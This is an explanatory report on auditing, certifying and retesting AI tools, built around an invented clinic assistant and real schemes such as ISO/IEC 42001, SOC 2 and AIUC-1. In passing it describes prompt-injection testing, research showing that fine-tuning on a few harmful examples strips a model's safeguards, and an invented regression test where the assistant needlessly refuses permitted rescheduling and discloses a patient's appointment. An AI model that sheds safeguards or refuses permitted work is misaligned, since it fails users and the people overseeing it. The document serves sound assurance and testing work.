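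Scores also reflect the effort companies put into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could add facts that no outsider would have found. The clinics will get more from the list of indicators than from any company's total score, because they can turn the indicators into questions for the provider and the model's developer.

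### How much to disclose, and to whom

Companies have real reasons to withhold some information. Google told the index's researchers that details of its training data could help attackers poison it, and that figures on computing power and model design could help competitors or criminals work out how it builds its models. Anthropic said the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary.

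The security argument against disclosure is stronger for exact details, such as the wording of a filter, than for general descriptions. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues judge that companies can describe these protections in the detail the index requires with little or no loss of security.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business, but the leading developers may risk more by doing the same. IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, and a company that has spent far more has more to lose if a rival copies its methods. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their training data, which is a poor reason for the public to accept not having that information.

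Another objection is that few people read notices, so adding more achieves little. The Commission itself warns of "banner blindness", where people see so many notices that they stop noticing them. This is a good argument against giving patients long notices. Patients can instead get a short message when it matters, such as a reminder to check with the insurer just after the assistant has answered a question about cover. The clinics' staff can read the full list of known faults on patients' behalf.

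Tiered disclosure meets many of these objections by giving each audience a different level of detail. Patients would learn what the assistant can and can't do. The clinics would also receive a summary of its standing instructions and permissions under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor would read the full text. Illinois similarly lets developers publish a redacted audit report. But the company decides what goes in each tier and can label an embarrassing fact a security risk. The auditor should therefore compare the public version with the full one and report whether the omissions change its meaning.

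### Checking three claims about the clinic assistant

The auditor selects three claims from the provider's documents and checks them in late May 2027. The claims and results are invented.

**"Every conversation opens with a notice that you are talking to an AI system." This is true.** A program searches the past 30 days of logs, about 1.2 million conversations, and finds the notice at the start of every one. The logs show what the software sent, but a badly designed web page could have hidden the notice, so the auditor also opens the assistant on the clinics' live website, on different devices and in both languages. The notice appears each time.

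**"The assistant answers 96% of billing questions correctly." This is true but misleading.** The provider had tested 500 questions, and the auditor gets almost the same result with the same set. The auditor then draws 400 billing questions at random from the masked logs and has billing staff mark the answers. The assistant gets 324 right (81%):

| Type of question | In the provider's test? | Correct answers |
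| --- | --- | --- |
| Amounts, due dates and payments | Yes | 288 of 300 (96%) |
| Whether insurance covers a procedure | No | 36 of 100 (36%) |

The provider had left out questions about insurance cover because the answers differ between insurers. A clinic manager who read the claim would reasonably expect it to include those questions. The auditor recommends publishing both percentages and how many questions each is based on. The clinics can also have the assistant pass questions about cover to their staff.

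Some of the tool's replies come from an older model, although the provider claims in its technical documentation that every reply comes from the version dated 15 November 2026. The developer's invoices list two models, which leads the auditor to a setting that sends conversations to the older model when the main one is busy. According to the logs, this happened in 24,000 conversations over the past 30 days, or 2% of the total. An auditor who had checked only 20 conversations at random would have had a 67% chance of finding none of them.

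Nobody at the provider meant to deceive anyone. An engineer had added the setting during an outage, and the person who maintained the documentation didn't know about it. The claim is still false, and it affects the rest of the audit because the security testers attacked only the newer model. The provider can switch off the older model, or pay for tests of it and correct the documentation. If it only corrects the documentation, about 800 conversations a day will still go to a model that the auditor hasn't tested.

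## Choosing a certification scheme and reading a certificate

Once the provider has fixed the faults in the clinic assistant, it will want something to show its next customer. The clinics' audit report won't serve well, because it is long and the clinics wrote its criteria for their own risks. A certificate against a published standard is easier to show and compare, but the main schemes examine very different things:

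| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | Tests of the tool itself | How long it lasts | Checks in between | Uptake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | How an organisation manages its AI work | Certification body | No | Three years | Yearly audit | Most of the largest AI and cloud companies |
| **SOC 2** | A company's controls over an information system | Licensed accounting firm | Not usually | No expiry date; describes a past date or period | None, but buyers expect a new report each year | Very common among US software suppliers |
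| **AIUC-1** | A named AI agent | The company AIUC tests the agent; an auditor checks the controls | Yes | One year | Tests at least every three months | New; holders include KPMG and BlackLine |
| **GDPR Article 42 seals** | Specified processing of personal data | Accredited certification body or data protection regulator | Depends on the seal | Up to three years | Set by each scheme | Small |
| **HITRUST AI security certification** | Security controls around an AI system | Outside assessor, then HITRUST | Not usually | One or two years | A check after the first year of a two-year certificate | Mainly US health care |
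| **STAR for AI** | Controls of an AI service | Level 1: the company itself; Level 2: outside auditor | No | Level 2 depends on the audit it extends | As for that audit | Public registry lists the holders |
| **AI Verify** | An AI system | The company, or a tester it hires | Yes | No certificate | None | Companies need not report their use |

Auditors price each job separately, mainly by the number of staff, sites and systems they have to examine, so average prices are of little use to a buyer. AI Verify's software is free.

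### ISO/IEC 42001 and its audit cycle

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard published in December 2023. It requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. The company must also assess how its AI could affect people. An annex lists 38 controls, and *AI Governance and Assurance* (Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati, 2026) groups them under subjects such as data, the life cycle of an AI system and suppliers. The company decides which controls apply to it and explains its choices in a Statement of Applicability.

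One of the controls requires the provider to define how it will test the clinic assistant and what counts as a pass, and then to keep to that. The standard does not set the pass mark.

The audit follows a three-year cycle, outlined in the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*:

1. **Stage 1.** The auditors read the provider's policies, risk assessments and Statement of Applicability to see whether the system is complete on paper. They might find that nobody has considered what happens to a patient who receives the wrong bill.
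2. **Stage 2.** The auditors check whether staff do what the documents describe. They interview engineers, draw a sample of changes to the assistant and look for the approvals.
3. **Decision.** If the provider meets the requirements, the certification body issues a certificate for three years.
4. **Surveillance audits.** The body comes back at least once a year for a shorter check.
5. **Recertification.** Before the three years end, the body does another full audit.

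AWS, Amazon's cloud business, received its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. The original certificate covered only Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe, so customers could not rely on it for other AWS services.

Anda Bologa of CEPA, a policy research centre, lists Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the other holders and calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark". Bologa points out that a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. In the UK, the accreditation pilot led UKAS to accredit BSI in January 2026, making BSI the first body it approved to issue these certificates.

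An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the EU's AI Act. In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published a separate quality management standard for providers of high-risk systems. Once the European Commission formally recognises that standard, it will create a presumption of compliance for the duties it covers. Bologa expects many companies to adopt both standards and warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

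### From a finding to a decision

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, classes nonconformities as major or minor. A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, and minor if it doesn't. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can add up to a major one.

Suppose the auditors sample 20 changes to the clinic assistant and find that an engineer made one without approval during an outage. That is probably a minor nonconformity. If seven of the 20 had no approval, the procedure isn't working, and the auditors would record a major one.

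The provider must then make a correction, which fixes the individual case, for example by removing the unapproved setting. It must also take corrective action, which addresses the cause. If engineers skip approval because no manager is on call at night, the provider could put one on call and have the software cancel any emergency change that nobody approves within a day.

The certification body has to see evidence that the provider has dealt with any major nonconformity before it issues a certificate. If it can't confirm this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to accept the provider's plan for fixing it, and the auditors check the result at their next visit. A provider can therefore receive a certificate while it still has several minor nonconformities. The certificate won't list them, so a buyer should ask for the list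 of nonconformities and evidence that the provider has closed them.

The auditors recommend a result, but people at the certification body who took no part in the audit make the decision. They can refuse the certificate or ask for more evidence. This is a useful check on an auditor who has grown friendly with the client, though everyone involved still works for a body that the client pays.

A certification body can suspend a certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses a surveillance audit. A company can also request a suspension. Suspension normally lasts no more than six months. If the company hasn't solved the problem by then, the body withdraws the certificate or removes the failing part from its scope.

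### Reading a real certificate

The certification body LL-C (2026) issued an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to Auditdata, a Danish company that makes software for hearing clinics. The certificate fits on one page:

| Entry | On Auditdata's certificate | What a buyer should check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Holder** | Auditdata A/S, at one address in Copenhagen | Is this the company that will sign the contract, or a parent or sister company? |
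| **Standard** | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Does the standard cover an organisation or a product? |
| **Scope** | Using AI "to support software development, operation, and continual improvement of products", in consulting and in internal work | Does this include the tool on sale? |
| **Statement of Applicability** | Version 02, 12 March 2026 | Which of the 38 controls did the company leave out, and why? |
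| **Last audit on site** | 2 April 2026 | What has the company released since? |
| **Decision** | 9 April 2026 | Did someone outside the audit team make it? |
| **Next check** | By 9 April 2027 | Did it take place, and what did it find? |
| **Validity** | 9 April 2026 to 8 April 2029 | Has the body suspended or withdrawn the certificate? |
| **Verification** | Certificate number and an online code | Does the body's own website show the same details? |

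The scope needs the most careful reading. Auditdata's certificate describes AI as something the company uses in its work and names no product, whereas AWS listed four services. A clinic buying an Auditdata product with an AI feature should ask the company in writing whether the audit covered that feature, because the certificate alone doesn't make this clear. The answer may well be yes, since "operation" of products is a broad term.

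The certificate also contains the sentence "This certificate does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services." Auditdata may tell customers that it has a certified management system, but it may not put an ISO/IEC 42001 mark on its software. ISO/IEC 17021-1 has the same rule for all management system certificates, because a mark on a product suggests that someone has tested the product. A supplier that advertises an "ISO 42001 certified chatbot" has either misunderstood its certificate or is trying to mislead buyers.

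The wording names no accreditation body. An accreditor usually appears as a logo, so a buyer should look for one and then check LL-C's entry in that accreditor's register. Older certificates may carry the mark of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), the association through which accreditors recognised each other's work. According to a later notice on IAF's archived page *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021), the forum closed on 1 January 2026. The Global Accreditation Cooperation has replaced it, so an old IAF mark is not a sign of fraud, but a buyer can no longer check it with the forum.

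A copy of a certificate on a supplier's website looks the same after the certification body suspends the certificate, so the buyer should use the verification code or call the body to check whether the certificate is still valid.

### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 audit produces a report, not a certificate. A licensed accounting firm examines a company's controls under rules from the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. The report can cover five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is always included, and the company chooses which of the others to add. A supplier can therefore have a favorable SOC 2 report that doesn't cover privacy.

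The report is often a hundred pages long, and most buyers read only the opinion at the front. An unqualified opinion means that the auditor found no serious problem. A qualified opinion means that something failed, an adverse opinion means that the failures were widespread, and a disclaimer means that the auditor couldn't get enough evidence. Three other parts deserve as much attention:

- **Tests and exceptions.** A Type 2 report lists each control, how the auditor tested it and what went wrong. An auditor can give an unqualified opinion even though two of 25 sampled accounts stayed open after their owners had left. An ISO certificate offers no such detail.
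- **Suppliers left out.** The company may exclude its suppliers' controls from the examination, which auditors call the carve-out method. The clinic assistant's report would probably leave out both the cloud company and the model's developer.
- **Duties of the customer.** The report lists what customers must do for the controls to work. If the clinics never tell the provider which of their staff have left, the provider can't close those accounts.

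SOC 2 has been slow to address AI. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes a draft that adds "points of focus" on prompt manipulation, data poisoning, model monitoring and the management of training data. Points of focus help an auditor interpret a criterion but are not separate requirements. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the changes will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. The AICPA is also revising the rules on how a company describes its system in the report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). For now, a buyer should assume that a SOC 2 examination did not include attacks on the AI unless the report lists them among the tests.

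### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

AIUC-1 certifies individual AI agents. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

A company first chooses which agent to assess. Companies with several usually begin with the riskiest, according to Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited. AIUC's staff then help the company find and close gaps. AIUC tests the agent, while an accredited firm collects evidence about the company's controls and writes the report. Schellman says this usually takes four to eight weeks. Fin, which sells customer service agents, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that it takes four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, provided the agent undergoes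 technical tests at least every three months.

These tests are the scheme's main advantage because they can expose faults that an inspection of policies can easily miss. For example, the clinic assistant's message function would send a message to any recipient the model named. Holders tend to advertise the number of tests. KPMG (2026) announced that aIQ Capture, its platform for collecting knowledge within organisations, had been through more than 900, but those tests covered several subjects. If 180 of them had been prompt injections and none had succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the injection success rate would still be about 1.7% (3 divided by 180). KPMG also described itself as the first of the four largest accounting firms to achieve the certification, although the certificate covers only one platform.

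The scheme's structure is harder to defend because AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certification bodies from recommending specific solutions to their clients, but AIUC sets its own rules and helps companies close the gaps it finds. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

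AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when an agent they certified causes harm. This argument is somewhat convincing for losses that lead to large claims, but less so for a patient's leaked diagnosis. Its strength also depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself.

Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to include. The clinic assistant's provider could therefore submit an agent without the message function. Zeltser adds that vendors can meet some of the controls on safety and society with documents alone. Buyers should ask which tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and should request the latest quarterly results as well as the yearly report. They should also ask who carried out each part of the assessment. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers only the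 audit of operational controls, so BSI's involvement wouldn't mean that BSI had tested the agent by attacking it.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells such audits, welcomes combining established assurance methods with quarterly retesting, but says stronger methods can't guarantee credible results if assessors lack expertise or independence.

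SOC 2 and AIUC-1 complement each other. SOC 2 covers passwords, backups and staff accounts, and AIUC-1 adds attacks on the agent. SOC 2 auditors must follow their profession's independence rules, but pairing the two doesn't put AIUC's tests under independent supervision. Companies are adopting AIUC-1 anyway. BlackLine, which sells financial software, announced in November that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform", a narrow category, to earn the certification (Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

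### Data-protection seals

Article 42 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, lets companies obtain a certificate or seal for particular ways of processing personal data, but not one that declares the whole company "GDPR compliant". The clinics could seek a certificate for booking appointments by chat, and the provider could seek one for the processing it does on the clinics' behalf.

Approval is stricter than for most commercial badges. A scheme's owner writes the criteria, and a national data protection regulator has to approve them. If the EDPB approves them instead, the scheme can be used across the EU as a European Data Protection Seal. Europrivacy became the first such seal in October 2022. Once the criteria are approved, an accredited certification body or the regulator itself checks a company's data processing against them.

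An Article 42 certificate lasts for up to three years. The certification body must withdraw it if the company stops meeting the criteria, and a regulator can order the body to do so. The body must also tell the regulator why it granted or withdrew each certificate. If it neglects its duties, it can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so it has more to lose than a seller of ordinary privacy seals.

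A seal helps a company show that it complies, and regulators take it into account when they set a fine. It doesn't reduce the company's legal responsibility. If the clinic assistant disclosed a patient's bill, the clinics would be responsible with or without a seal.

The scheme's criteria determine how far the certifier examines the AI. Under a scheme written for databases, the certifier might check deletion dates and contracts but not whether a model can reproduce its training data. A buyer should read the criteria, then look for the scheme in the EDPB's public register. Badges from training courses don't appear there. A certificate for ISO/IEC 27701, a management system standard for privacy, is a serious qualification, but it isn't an Article 42 certificate either.

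### HITRUST, STAR for AI and AI Verify

HITRUST is a US company whose security certificates are popular in health care. In late 2024 it added a certification for AI security, with up to 44 requirements. A company can get it only together with one of HITRUST's general security certificates, so the assessment also covers the servers and accounts around the AI. An outside firm does the assessment, and HITRUST reviews the work before issuing the certificate, which is a strength of the scheme. The assessment covers safeguards against attack but doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

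The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, runs STAR for AI, a public registry with two levels. Companies fill in a questionnaire based on the alliance's list of AI controls. Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* counts 247 control objectives in the list and 320 questions in the questionnaire. At Level 1, the company assesses itself and can have software score its answers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* calls one result a "Level 1 certification", although no third party has done an audit.

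Level 2 requires an outside assessment. When it opened in November 2025, companies needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate (Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*). They can now also build on SOC 2 or on ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. Since June 2026, companies in the registry have been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to their entry (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The alliance contributes to the AIUC-1 standard, so its listing of the mark is not an independent endorsement. The registry is useful for finding a supplier's documents, but buyers need to check the level before they trust an entry.

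Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 and later released its software for anyone to use. It combines technical tests with a checklist about the company's procedures and produces a report. A related tool, Moonshot, tests language models. A company can run these tools itself, so the result is a first-party check unless it hires someone else to run them. The clinic assistant's provider could use the tools to prepare for an audit.

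### How a well-run organisation can ship an unsafe tool

If the provider had held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when it released version 4.2, an auditor who sampled that release would have found every record in order. Managers had approved a test plan with 3,000 known attacks, the assistant resisted all of them, two managers signed the release, and staff filed the results. The message function would still have sent a patient's details to anyone the model named, because nobody had thought to test it.

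The standard permits this because the company sets its own test plan and decides which risks to accept. Good auditors may ask why a plan omits an obvious danger, but they have a limited number of days for the whole organisation and may never open the tool. The tool could also be outside the certificate's scope, or the company could have released it after the audit.

There is still a good case for management-system certificates. Routinely testing every version can protect patients for years, whereas a single test result describes only one version. Companies with dozens of AI tools can't pay outsiders to attack each one every month. A management audit can also find faults that attacks don't reveal. For example, an auditor who compares the live settings with the approved changes could discover that the clinic assistant was sending some conversations to an older model.

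The case for product testing is that patients are harmed by what the tool does, whatever the company's paperwork looks like. Testing also gives the company less control over the result, provided someone else picks the tests. But testers see only the version they test. If tests are quarterly, a fault that appears at a random time will be present for about six weeks, on average, before the next test. If the fault made the assistant disclose data in one conversation out of 10,000, there would be about 180 disclosures before the testers returned, and they might still miss the fault.

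BSI sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification and testing of models and data as separate services. Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati, who work at BSI, describe the testing as complementary to the certification. In March 2026, the uses BSI listed as supported for testing included classification, object detection and biometric identification, but not conversational assistants.

### Whether certificates improve outcomes

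It is too early to judge the AI schemes by their results. No three-year ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has yet run its full term, and AIUC-1 is even newer. A clean surveillance audit or a high number of tests shows only that auditors did some work. To show a benefit, researchers would have to compare incidents at certified companies with incidents at similar uncertified ones.

Older standards provide some indirect evidence. David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies in a 2010 study of ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. Companies that adopted it were more likely to survive than similar companies that didn't, and the survivors' sales and pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The companies chose whether to adopt the standard, so those that did may have had better managers to begin with. The study gives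 fair reason to think that the discipline of following a standard helps a business, but it is only weak evidence that accidents will fall by much.

HITRUST reported that 0.59% of the environments it had certified suffered a breach in 2024. This figure comes from the company that sells the certificates, lacks a comparison with similar uncertified organisations, and leaves out breaches that nobody noticed or reported. The comparison of websites with and without TRUSTe's privacy seal suggests that certified sites can be less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

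Certificates can still help a buyer spot a supplier that has no test records or refuses to be inspected, but they don't justify a statement such as "certified tools leak less data".

### A combination for the clinic assistant

For a clinic group in the United States, the following would be a sensible package:

1. **The clinics' own audit.** The five criteria in its scope statement match the clinics' risks more closely than any published scheme does, so a certificate shouldn't replace it.
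2. **A SOC 2 Type 2 report** on the provider, covering security, confidentiality and privacy. It would take over much of the routine checking of accounts, backups and deletion, and leave the clinics' auditor more time to attack the assistant.
3. **AIUC-1 certification** of the assistant, with the records connection and message function in scope, in English and Spanish. The quarterly tests are the reason to choose it. Because of AIUC's conflicting interests, the clinics should have their own auditor repeat a few of the tests.
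4. **Existing certificates from the suppliers.** The cloud company and the model's developer probably have several already, and asking for them costs nothing.

The provider can buy the second and third together through the joint offering. ISO/IEC 42001 can wait because the provider has one product and a small staff, and the clinics' auditor already reads its change records. The money would be better spent on testing. The certificate would become more useful if the provider started selling several AI tools. Sensiba, an audit firm, notes that the controls in the two schemes overlap, so the earlier work wouldn't be wasted. Clinics in the EU might prefer an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to SOC 2, and could ask for an Article 42 seal if a suitable scheme covers this kind of processing.

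Even the full package would leave several risks uncovered:

- **The model's developer.** No one in this package checks whether it deletes patients' text or trains on it. Its own certificates may cover its management, or a different service.
- **Wrong answers about insurance.** A general test for invented answers wouldn't use the rules of the clinics' insurers, so it could miss these errors.
- **Rare disclosures.** The quarterly tests would probably be too few to find them.
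- **The clinics' own conduct.** If a receptionist shares a password or uploads the wrong patient's letter, the provider's certificates are beside the point.

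## Deciding whether an update needs a new audit

By July 2027 the clinics have an audit report on releases 4.2 and 4.2.1 of the assistant, running on the model version dated 15 November 2026. The provider plans release 4.3 for August. The clinics can't afford to repeat the whole audit for every release, but if they ignore releases, the report will soon describe a version no longer in use. They and the provider need to agree in advance how to decide which updates need a new audit.

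### What can change

| What changes | Example | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Underlying model** | A newer version replaces the one the auditor tested | Model developer, provider |
| **Instructions** | The assistant must now give shorter answers | Provider |
| **Connected tools** | The assistant gains a function for card payments | Provider |
| **Data sources** | The help pages now include insurers' rules | Provider, clinics |
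| **Permissions** | The assistant may cancel appointments without asking staff | Provider, clinics |
| **Users** | A children's clinic joins the group | Clinics |
| **Purpose** | The assistant starts to advise on symptoms | Provider, clinics |

A model's developer can change an audited tool without any action by the tool's provider. If the provider's software requests the model by its brand name, the developer can substitute a newer version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a coding task that Claude Sonnet 4 completed without error one day. The next day, the result failed a test for safe encoding. The researchers suspect an unannounced change to the developer's infrastructure, but their trial was small and manual, and a model's output is partly random, so the failure could also be due to chance.

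The change can also come from a connected system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital where one vendor's software scores patients' surgical risk and another vendor's software uses the score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. If the first vendor retrains its software on newer patients, the alarms could become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm software.

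The provider can request a dated model version and use its contract to require notice of changes. These steps only give the provider more time, because developers eventually retire old versions.

### How far behaviour shifts between versions

A newer model usually does better on average but can fail at tasks the older one got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five pairs of successive small models that anyone can download. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, but on one set of programming problems, each newer model failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the older one had solved. On another set, the older model's confidence in its answers poorly predicted which problems the newer model would newly fail. A provider therefore can't rely on retesting only the questions that the older model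 was unsure about.

Instructions written for one model may also work poorly with its successor. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared models' grades of how well a passage answers a search query with people's grades. Under one set of instructions, GPT-4o mini gave the same grade as people 55.8% of the time and GPT-5 mini only 35.6%. Under a second set, GPT-5 mini did better, matching people 45.1% of the time against 39.0% for GPT-4o mini. The provider therefore has to test the new model with the instructions the provider uses, whatever scores the developer has published.

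Both studies measured accuracy, but an update can also make a model less safe. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) examined fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful request. Harmless training data also weakened its safeguards, though less. That model is old and the effect may be smaller now, but a provider that fine-tunes a model on its own booking conversations should repeat the security tests.

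Updates can also improve safety. The prompt injections that Dziemian and colleagues replayed worked far less often on Gemini 3 Pro than on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The provider can't predict from these numbers how a new model would affect the clinic assistant, so it has to measure the effect.

### Record, retest or reopen

For each change, the provider answers these questions in order:

1. Does the change take the assistant outside the audit's scope statement, or remove a safeguard that the auditor relied on? If so, the auditor reopens the audit, decides which findings still hold, tests the rest and issues a new conclusion.
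2. If not, could the change affect the evidence for any of the audit's criteria? If so, the provider retests the affected parts.
3. If the answer to both questions is no, the provider records the change, the reason for it and who approved it.

| Outcome | Triggers for the clinic assistant |
| --- | --- |
| **Record** | New button colours; corrected opening hours; a software fix that doesn't alter what the assistant can read, write or do |
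| **Retest** | A new model version; edited instructions; a new source of documents; a changed filter; a new records system at one clinic |
| **Reopen** | A new purpose; a new group of users, such as children; a third language; a new power to act without approval; a retest showing that the live version fails a criterion |

Other fields use similar triggers. For AI that helps laboratories detect drug-resistant infections, *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* calls for new checks when the site, instrument or interface changes, or when the patients are materially different.

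A retest can be narrow if the auditor knows what each finding depends on. A new model version could affect disclosures and resistance to attack, so the provider repeats those tests. It doesn't affect whether two managers approve each change. The restriction on who can receive messages also stays in place, because ordinary software enforces it whichever model is running.

Small changes add up. Suppose the contract lets each release be up to one percentage point less accurate than the previous one. Eight releases that each lose half a point would all pass, but the assistant would end up four points less accurate. The provider should therefore compare every release with the one the auditor tested.

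The provider also has a reason to call every change minor, so the clinics should receive the full list of changes each month, and the auditor should recheck a random sample of those the provider only recorded.

### A regression test of release 4.3

A regression test runs the same cases before and after an update to find what the update has broken. Release 4.3 uses a newer model version, so the provider runs 1,000 test conversations on both releases. The results are invented:

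| | 4.3 passes | 4.3 fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **4.2.1 passes** | 910 | 30 |
| **4.2.1 fails** | 12 | 48 |

The pass rate falls from 94.0% to 92.2%. To find out whether this could be chance, the provider looks only at the 42 cases whose result changed. If the two releases were equally good, about 21 cases would newly fail and 21 would newly pass. McNemar's test measures how far the results are from that even split:

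(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7

If the releases were equally good, a value at least this large would occur about 0.6% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.006), so the new release is probably worse. The model's output is partly random, so some cases would change even without an update. The test allows for this because about as many of those cases would improve as worsen.

The test doesn't show how much the decline matters, so somebody has to read the 30 new failures:

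| What went wrong | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| The reply leaves out the clinic's phone number | 19 |
| The assistant refuses to move an appointment that it could move | 8 |
| The assistant gives the wrong amount owed | 2 |
| The assistant reveals an appointment to another patient with the same name | 1 |

McNemar's test gives the missing phone number and the disclosed appointment equal weight. If the disclosure had been the only case to change, the statistic would have been 1² / 1 = 1 (*p* ≈ 0.32), and a provider that looked only at the *p*-value would have released the update. If the totals had been reversed, with 12 new failures and 30 new passes, the average would have improved, but the disclosure would have been just as serious.

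The provider runs that case 200 times on each release. Release 4.3 reveals the appointment nine times and release 4.2.1 never does, so the update almost certainly caused the fault. The provider holds back release 4.3, and the audit of 4.2.1 remains valid. If 4.2.1 had revealed the appointment too, the fault would have been in the live tool and the auditor would have had to reopen the audit.

A fixed set of cases also becomes less useful over time, because engineers learn to satisfy it. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, recommends adding fresh cases that differ from the old ones. It also measures the share of requests for which two versions produce different types of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. A changed outcome is a reason to look at the case, but the new outcome may be better. The measure would miss the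 two wrong amounts, because both versions answered, so the provider also has to check whether answers are correct.

### Substantial modification in EU law

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act asks whether a change is a "substantial modification". Schnurr explains that a change made after launch is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
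- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose that the assessment covered.

The law treats a substantially modified system as a new one, so it needs a new conformity assessment. The Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, says a company need not repeat tests of aspects the change doesn't affect. A customer that substantially modifies a system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

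Schnurr's example is a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes are probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer retrains the tool on the past year's applications or adjusts its scoring weights, or if the vendor switches to a newer language model. The Act sets no numerical threshold for a substantial change, and in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines.

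*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe planned changes for them to be exempt. A provider that wrote "improvements to the language model" in its first assessment could try to exempt almost any change.

The test also applies to one change at a time, so a series of small updates could transform a system without any of them being substantial. Schnurr suggests periodically checking their combined effect, but argues that routine updates should normally stay outside the regime. His paper is part of a series supported by Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and other companies that would benefit from lighter rules. His argument still has merit, because a provider that fears a new assessment may delay useful improvements.

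The clinic assistant isn't a high-risk system, so its provider doesn't have to apply this test.

### Changes approved in advance by the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device have planned changes approved along with the device. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which is optional. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides the plan into three parts:

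1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, including the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

Before releasing an update to the device, the maker checks whether the plan lists the change and whether the update followed the protocol and achieved the required results. If so, the maker documents the update and releases it without a new submission. Otherwise, the maker has to assess the change under the ordinary rules and will probably need a new submission.

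The FDA's example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of an imaging drug. The plan lets the maker speed up detection, provided accuracy stays above a set level. The maker can release a retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate without a new submission, but a version for a different dose of the drug needs one because the plan didn't include that change.

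Fibresolve, a tool that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has been through an update of this kind. Its plan required the new version to meet the accuracy targets set for the original, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The developers also had to keep patients in the training data out of the test data and confirm that no subgroup of patients got worse results than before.

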